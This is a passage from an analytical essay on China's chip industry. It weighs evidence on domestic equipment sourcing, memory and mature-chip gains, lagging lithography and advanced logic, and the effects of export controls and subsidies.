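Beijing has not published the rule. Reuters reported it based on three unnamed people, and the industry ministry did not respond to Reuters. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade barriers, lists the rule as in force from December 31, 2025, but the entry seems to repeat the news coverage rather than confirm the rule independently. Reuters reported that officials had already been applying the rule for months by then.

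Some companies want to go further. The memory maker YMTC plans to buy up to 70 percent of the equipment for its fourth flash-memory factory from Chinese suppliers, well above the share at its existing plants, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) adds that advanced flash memory still depends on foreign equipment.

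### How much of the equipment is Chinese?

By the usual estimate, China's chip industry sourced 35 percent of its equipment domestically in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Van Gerven (2026), in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, attributes the figure to the China Semiconductor Industry Association. South Korea has some of the world's largest chipmakers, but its own toolmakers supply only about 20 percent of the equipment in its fabs, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*.

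The 35 percent figure is a share of the number of machines. Domestic suppliers received only about 23 percent of what Chinese companies spent on new equipment in 2025, according to the Chinese research firm Jiwei. If both figures describe the same year's purchases, a Chinese machine costs on average a little over half as much as a foreign one.

The 35 percent probably covers machines that Chinese fabs installed during 2025, which is also the natural reading of *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang 2026). 이 takes it to cover all the equipment already in the fabs, but that is hard to believe. For the Chinese share of all machines to rise from 25 to 35 percent in one year, the total number of machines would have to grow by about 15 percent if every new one were Chinese, and by two-thirds if only half were.

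Whether China hit its target depends on the measure. CSIS says the 35 percent figure beat a Made in China 2025 goal of 30 percent for equipment, but China missed that goal when measured by spending. The 50 percent rule is also ambiguous, because Reuters does not specify whether it means half the machines or half the budget. If the rule counts machines, a fab could meet it with cheap Chinese ones and still spend most of its money abroad.

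Individual types of machine also differ widely from the average. The table's figures for the Chinese market come from van Gerven and, for cleaning, from a Reuters estimate. The world market shares come from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Type of machine | Chinese suppliers' share in China | Chinese suppliers' share of the world market, 2025 |
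|---|---|---|
| Photoresist removal and cleaning | about 50% | 10.2% (etching and cleaning together) |
| Etching | above 40% | 10.2% (etching and cleaning together) |
| Thin-film deposition | above 40% | 9.8% |
| Wafer polishing | no figure | 12.6% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% | no figure |
| Lithography | 18% | 0.2% |

The two lithography figures cannot both be shares of spending. If Chinese suppliers had 18 percent of their home market and only 0.2 percent of the world's, China would be buying only about 1 percent of the world's lithography equipment, and it buys far more than that. The 18 percent figure probably includes cheaper machines for less demanding work. Reuters found that state-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. The average order was about 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000,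 which is far too little for an advanced machine.

This may be starting to change. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun manufacturing immersion lithography machines, a more advanced type that prints through a film of water.

There is no comparable market share figure for 2026 yet, though 이 expects the first half to show a further rise. Company accounts are consistent with that. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent. But a buying rule can give a toolmaker orders without making those orders profitable. The companies' gross margins mostly did not improve, and the two biggest jumps in profit came largely from items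 unrelated to selling equipment.

Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, reports that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity in early 2026 and raised prices on older chips, largely because of demand from Chinese customers.

Beijing is also using standards again, in a milder form. In November 2026 China issued its first quality standard for chipmaking equipment, and Naura led the drafting, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness*. A common standard could make fabs more willing to try a new supplier, but it could also favor Naura.

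### Did export controls cause the change?

Goodrich told the Hoover Institution that China had been investing in equipment, materials, software, AI chips and memory before Washington restricted any of them. He agreed that the investment had become more intense and wider in scope since then, but would not say whether the controls or the general breakdown in relations had caused this.

CSIS gives export controls much more of the credit. For decades, Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic products, with disappointing results because foreign products were better. In 2021, even after seven years of heavy state support, Chinese toolmakers had only about 10 to 15 percent of their home market. Their share rose sharply after the United States and its allies tightened their controls in 2022 and 2023. A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC preferred American equipment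 and hardly gave Chinese suppliers a chance until the 2023 restrictions left the fabs "no choice."

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Goodrich is talking about investment and CSIS mostly about sales. SMIC could turn to Naura in 2023 only because Naura already had products to sell, partly thanks to years of state money. CSIS has the better evidence on the narrower question of why fabs finally started buying Chinese tools.

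It still gives the controls too much credit for the latest rise. The 50 percent rule pushes fabs toward Chinese machines even when foreign ones are available, and officials were already enforcing the rule when the ten-point jump came in 2025. Some of that jump may be a delayed effect of the controls, since fabs need time to test a new machine before they order many. It also mentions a worldwide equipment shortage, which sent Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers regardless of the controls. Nobody has separated these effects, and the rule may itself be a response to the controls.

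AI chips offer a partial test of whether the fear of another cutoff is enough to keep Chinese companies buying at home, because Washington has relaxed a restriction on them. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) found in December 2025 that the Chinese industry was still racing to replace foreign technology even as President Trump seemed ready to loosen the rules. The Trump administration then approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Beijing discouraged companies from buying American chips unless they absolutely had to, and was reportedly planning a cap on imports of advanced AI chips, according to CSIS. The planned cap suggests that fear of a cutoff is not enough on its own.

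## How well has the spending worked?

In a May 2024 article, ten years after the first Big Fund, Goodrich thought China had done well in older chips and memory but was still far behind in the most advanced chips. He wrote that China had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity for making chips on 300 mm wafers, the large discs that modern fabs use, up from 12 percent in 2014. Foreign companies had once done most of this manufacturing in China, but Chinese companies' share was growing. SMIC had tripled its revenue, doubled its capacity and become the world's third-largest foundry, and China had built a memory-chip industry "from nothing."

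But Chinese companies were two or three generations behind in leading-edge logic chips, which compute rather than store data, and still relied on imported machines for advanced lithography. Goodrich wrote that "money alone won't close the technology gap." He expected China to remain a "fast-follower" and to fall further behind in some areas.

The Semiconductor Industry Association had made similar forecasts in 2021. It expected Chinese companies to compete in memory, mature-node manufacturing and chip design, but to lag for some time in leading-edge manufacturing, high-end processors and advanced equipment. Most of these forecasts have held. The main exception so far is Goodrich's warning that China was building more factories than it needed.

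### Mature chips

China had about a third of the world's mature-chip manufacturing in 2023. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put its share at 33 percent in a November 2025 scorecard on Made in China 2025. Two other sources give similar estimates: *Thin Ice*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Kleinhans and Gormley, 2024), and *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to Congress by a former White House official who helped develop the export controls (McGuire, 2025).

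| Source | What it counts | 2015 | 2023 | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Capacity of China-based firms for mature logic chips | 19% | 33% | none |
| Goujon and colleagues | Production of mature chips | 17% | 31% | 39% (capacity) |
| McGuire | Production of mature chips | no figure | 34% | 47% |

SMIC has also kept growing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, 33.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). It ranked second by 2025 sales among companies that do only foundry work, according to 文's *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (2026). That ranking excludes Samsung, which also makes its own chips, so SMIC may not have really advanced from the third place Goodrich gave it.

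*China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) reports that China made 484 billion chips in 2025, nearly 350 percent more than in 2015. Chip counts make the growth look larger than capacity shares do, but they treat a cheap power chip the same as an expensive processor. The capacity shares are a better measure, and they support both Goodrich and SIA.

### Has China built too many fabs?

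Goodrich saw signs in 2024 that China was adding more supply than demand, with over 18 new fabs on the way that year. Chinese foundries were already in a price war, which had spread to rivals in Taiwan and South Korea.

Fabs are prone to price wars because much of their cost is fixed. Depreciation, mostly the cost of buildings and machines spread over their useful lives, made up about 42 percent of SMIC's cost of sales in the third quarter of 2026, by 凤凰网's calculation. SMIC bears that cost even when the machines are idle. A foundry with idle production lines therefore gains from almost any order that covers the materials, power and labor, even at a price too low to keep it in business in the long run.

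Goujon and colleagues tried to test for overcapacity, which they defined as companies producing well below about 80 percent of their capacity because the state keeps investing in them. They found the data inconclusive. The Chinese foundries SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip were using about the same share of their capacity as the world average, while the whole industry was adjusting after the pandemic.

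The evidence on prices was more worrying. According to industry reports, Chinese foundries were winning customers from GlobalFoundries, Samsung and Taiwan's PSMC by charging less, and foreign competitors were cutting their prices by 10 to 30 percent. China also accounted for 55 percent of the mature chip capacity that companies worldwide planned to add.

By late 2026 there was a shortage instead. SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter, and its average revenue per wafer was about 11 percent higher than a year before, partly because its product mix changed. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun expects a severe shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Zhao has a commercial interest in predicting a shortage, but prices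 so far support his forecast.

The shortage doesn't affect every product. In *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, the brokerage analysts 付 and 王 (2026) report that SMIC's management still sees weak demand for phone chips and cheaper consumer chips. The growth is coming from chips that support AI systems, such as controllers and specialty memory.

High utilization in China also doesn't rule out global overcapacity. SMIC earned 90.8 percent of its third-quarter revenue in China. If Beijing steers Chinese customers toward SMIC, SMIC's fabs fill up while foreign fabs lose orders. The Commission reports that Taiwan's Powerchip was already moving into other products because of Chinese competition. Testing for global overcapacity would require utilization figures for foreign fabs making the same kinds of chip.

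Goodrich was right about the 2024 price war, but there was no general glut by late 2026. The fabs that worried him are still there, though, and more are coming, so the risk will return if demand for AI falls.

### Memory

Memory is China's clearest success. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Its share of world DRAM revenue reached 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026). Its share slipped to 9 percent in the third quarter, still well above 5 percent a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research data reported by 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron sold more.

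YMTC makes NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps data when the power is off. Counterpoint first put YMTC's share of world shipments in the second quarter of 2026 at 14 percent (China Economic Review, *China’s YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers*, 2026). By October, the figure for that quarter was 16.5 percent, which may be a revision (권, *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*, 2026). YMTC ranks third by shipments on either figure, but fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that data centers use.

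SIA's forecast proved accurate. Goodrich was slightly too pessimistic about YMTC. He said sanctions had cut the company off from world markets, but it grew anyway, largely by supplying Chinese electronics makers.

The weak spot is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that feed data to AI chips. In *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected CXMT to make mostly the HBM2 generation in 2026, with a little HBM3. Samsung and SK Hynix are now expanding sales of HBM4, and Counterpoint thinks this could reduce CXMT's share of the DRAM market.

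### Advanced logic and AI chips

China's most advanced large-scale production is still at about 7 nm. In November 2025 McGuire told Congress that the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC had grown from two generations in 2019 to three. The gap was five generations counting only the processes with which China can make as many chips as it wants.

Triolo is more optimistic about where China is heading, but he describes its current position similarly. SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. These cannot print such fine patterns in one exposure, so SMIC prints a layer in several, and each extra exposure adds cost and the risk of a defect. A trade publication reported in December 2025 that SMIC had reached volume production at 5 nm. Triolo had heard rumors that any real 5 nm chips came from TSMC through third parties, and in early 2026 nobody had yet taken apart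 a Chinese product and clearly found a 5 nm chip made by SMIC.

China's output of AI chips depends heavily on the yield, the share of chips that work. Triolo quotes an estimate that 100,000 wafers with 30 good chips each would give China 3 million AI chips a year. Elsewhere he says SMIC reportedly gets fewer than ten good Huawei AI chips from a wafer that holds about 60. At that rate, the same 100,000 wafers would give fewer than 1 million.

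Limited wafer production is also a problem. In July 2026, Liang and Li wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited production was a more immediate constraint than Chinese companies' ability to design AI chips. This fits SIA's expectation that Chinese companies would be better at design than at leading-edge manufacturing.

McGuire estimated that China's best AI chip had 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one, and that by the end of 2027 Huawei's best chip would have only 4 percent of the power of Nvidia's. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* that Huawei has since moved its Ascend 960DT up by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. The original date was also in 2027, so this change alone does not affect the comparison for the end of that year.

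Triolo objects that comparing single chips is misleading, because Huawei can link many weaker ones into a powerful system. Huawei can do this, but a company whose chips are a fifth as powerful needs about five times as many, and China is short of the factory capacity to make them.

Chinese companies can have a large share of the domestic market despite this shortage. Analysts expect them to supply 90 percent of the country's AI accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. If China kept out all foreign chips, that share would be 100 percent even if Chinese companies made very few.

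Goodrich's forecast for advanced chips has held, including his doubt that China could make enough of them. Kennedy (2026) is harsher in *The Power of Innovation*, classifying advanced semiconductors as a "disruptive failure," meaning that Chinese policy may distort the world market without achieving much.

### Lithography

SIA expected Chinese toolmakers to offer strong equipment for 40 and 28 nm production within a few years. They largely have in etching and thin films, but lithography is late. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was due to finish a 28 nm machine in late 2022, but Triolo says the first one reached SMIC only in the summer of 2025. Another state-backed Shanghai company has since begun making machines of this type.

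SMEE has more experience with simpler "dry" machines, which print through air. Ma reports that the company claims customers have processed more than 10 million wafers on them.

The newest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and China has never been able to buy one. Triolo thinks a team led by Huawei has very probably produced EUV light with a prototype, but the machine also needs nearly perfect mirrors and a way to keep them free of the tin it vaporizes to make the light. In Triolo's best case, China makes small numbers of chips with EUV in 2027. Reuters reported that a working machine was unlikely before 2030, and McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

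In August 2026 Hsiao named lithography, high-end measuring tools and leading-edge chips as the areas where China had yet to close the gap. Goodrich's judgment that China depends on imported machines for advanced lithography still stands.

### What happened to the 70 percent target?

If the 70 percent target applied to chips, China missed it by a wide margin. The Commission also reads the target more broadly, so it judged chips against a more specific goal from the 2015 roadmap, which was to supply 50 percent of the home market by 2020. China reached 16.6 percent. The Commission expected local manufacturers to supply about 30 percent of China's chips by the end of 2025.

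It also warned against reading too much into the miss, because the roadmap relied on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese companies. Going from 16.6 to 30 percent in five years is a lot of progress, even though it falls far short of the target.

The rate also depends on what counts as Chinese and what counts as demand. A "local manufacturer" could be a foreign-owned plant in China. SIA estimated in 2021 that multinationals owned 30 percent of the chipmaking capacity there. Much of the demand comes from factories that put chips into products for export. In 2020 China produced 36 percent of the world's electronics but consumed only about a quarter. The table applies these proportions to the Commission's figure.

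| Definition | Rough rate for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Local manufacturers' share of all chips used in China | 30% |
| The same, without foreign-owned plants (30 × 0.7) | 21% |
| Local manufacturers' output against chips in goods consumed in China (30 × 36 ÷ 25) | 43% |

The second row assumes that foreign companies' share of output matches their share of capacity and has not changed, although it has probably fallen. The third generously assumes that no Chinese-made chips are exported inside other goods. Even so, the result is well short of 70 percent.

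The average also obscures a large difference between mature and advanced chips. The Commission cites analysts who think China could be self-sufficient in mature chips by 2030. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports a forecast of 66 percent self-sufficiency in advanced chips by 2035.

Trade figures are a poor substitute for any of these rates. China's chip imports were $385 billion in 2024, slightly more than in 2020, even though domestic production had grown. Exports more than doubled to $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026, which Ma presents as a sign of China's technological advance. Exports averaged about $102 billion a quarter, but SMIC and CXMT together sold only about $21 billion of chips in the third quarter, including domestic sales. Much of the rest of the exports probably came from foreign-owned plants in China and from foreign chips that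 Chinese companies only packaged. Higher memory prices also inflated the export total.

### Have the export controls failed?

Triolo and McGuire draw nearly opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Triolo says the American strategy of cutting China off at technological "choke points" has failed. Like CSIS, he says the controls pushed Chinese fabs toward Naura and AMEC. He thinks Washington can now slow these toolmakers only by letting American companies compete with them again.

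McGuire says the controls are "working—but not well enough." He thinks they have held China at 7 nm, but Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell to advanced Chinese fabs that American companies cannot supply, and can service machines there. In 2024 China bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire wants to ban sales to China of all equipment that handles 300 mm wafers, which would also affect mature chips, and to stop foreign engineers from servicing restricted machines.

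McGuire and Triolo both have a point, because McGuire is judging the chips China can make today and Triolo the equipment it may be able to make later. SMIC can be stuck at 7 nm while Naura improves quickly. But the controls were meant to hold back China's advanced chips, and by that standard it is too strong to say they "failed". Triolo himself writes that full freedom from American technology is "still quite distant" and that China would probably not break away from Nvidia in 2026.

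McGuire's evidence that the gap widened after the controls began also has a weakness, since TSMC might have pulled further ahead even without them. His case is strongest on EUV, where the controls have a direct effect. China cannot buy the machines, and making 5 nm chips without them is slow and wasteful.

McGuire also helped develop the policy he is defending, while Triolo relies heavily on unnamed industry sources whose claims are hard to check. Large numbers of 5 nm chips from SMIC, or a Chinese EUV machine in production before 2030, would support Triolo's view. If SMIC is still at 7 nm in 2028, McGuire will look right.

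### How much did the subsidies cause?

Chinese chipmakers grew after the state gave them money, but they might have grown without it. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 613 percent higher than a year earlier. World DRAM sales rose 369 percent over the same period, which Counterpoint attributes mainly to higher prices. CXMT's sales would have risen by that much if it had only kept its market share.

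CXMT also gained market share. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its chief executive credited greater capacity and faster production at new fabs, along with higher prices. State money helped pay for that capacity, but CXMT also benefited from a worldwide memory shortage, which left buyers more worried about supply than price.

To measure the effect of subsidies, a researcher would have to compare companies that received state money with similar ones that did not. If the first group grew by 80 percent and the second by 60, the subsidies would account for about 20 percentage points of the growth, not all 80.

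Even this could mislead, because a fund tries to pick companies that would have done well anyway. Comparing companies that narrowly won funding with ones that narrowly missed it would help, as would comparing cities whose chip funds started in different years. Researchers would still need to check whether the funded companies had simply taken engineers and customers from the others, since the industry as a whole gains little from that.

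The Commission's comparison of industries is a weaker test. It found that the industries that met their targets had received long-term state support, but chips had also received such support, totaling more than $150 billion by 2024. Two of the successful industries, shipbuilding and electrical equipment, were already on course before Made in China 2025.

The case for the subsidies is strongest in memory chips. SIA counted at least $16 billion of government investment in state-owned memory fabs between 2016 and 2021. A new memory maker has to spend billions before it can compete with Samsung, and few private investors would have taken that risk. Without state money, CXMT and YMTC probably wouldn't exist, but that money explains much less of CXMT's gross margin of nearly 90 percent, which came during a global shortage.
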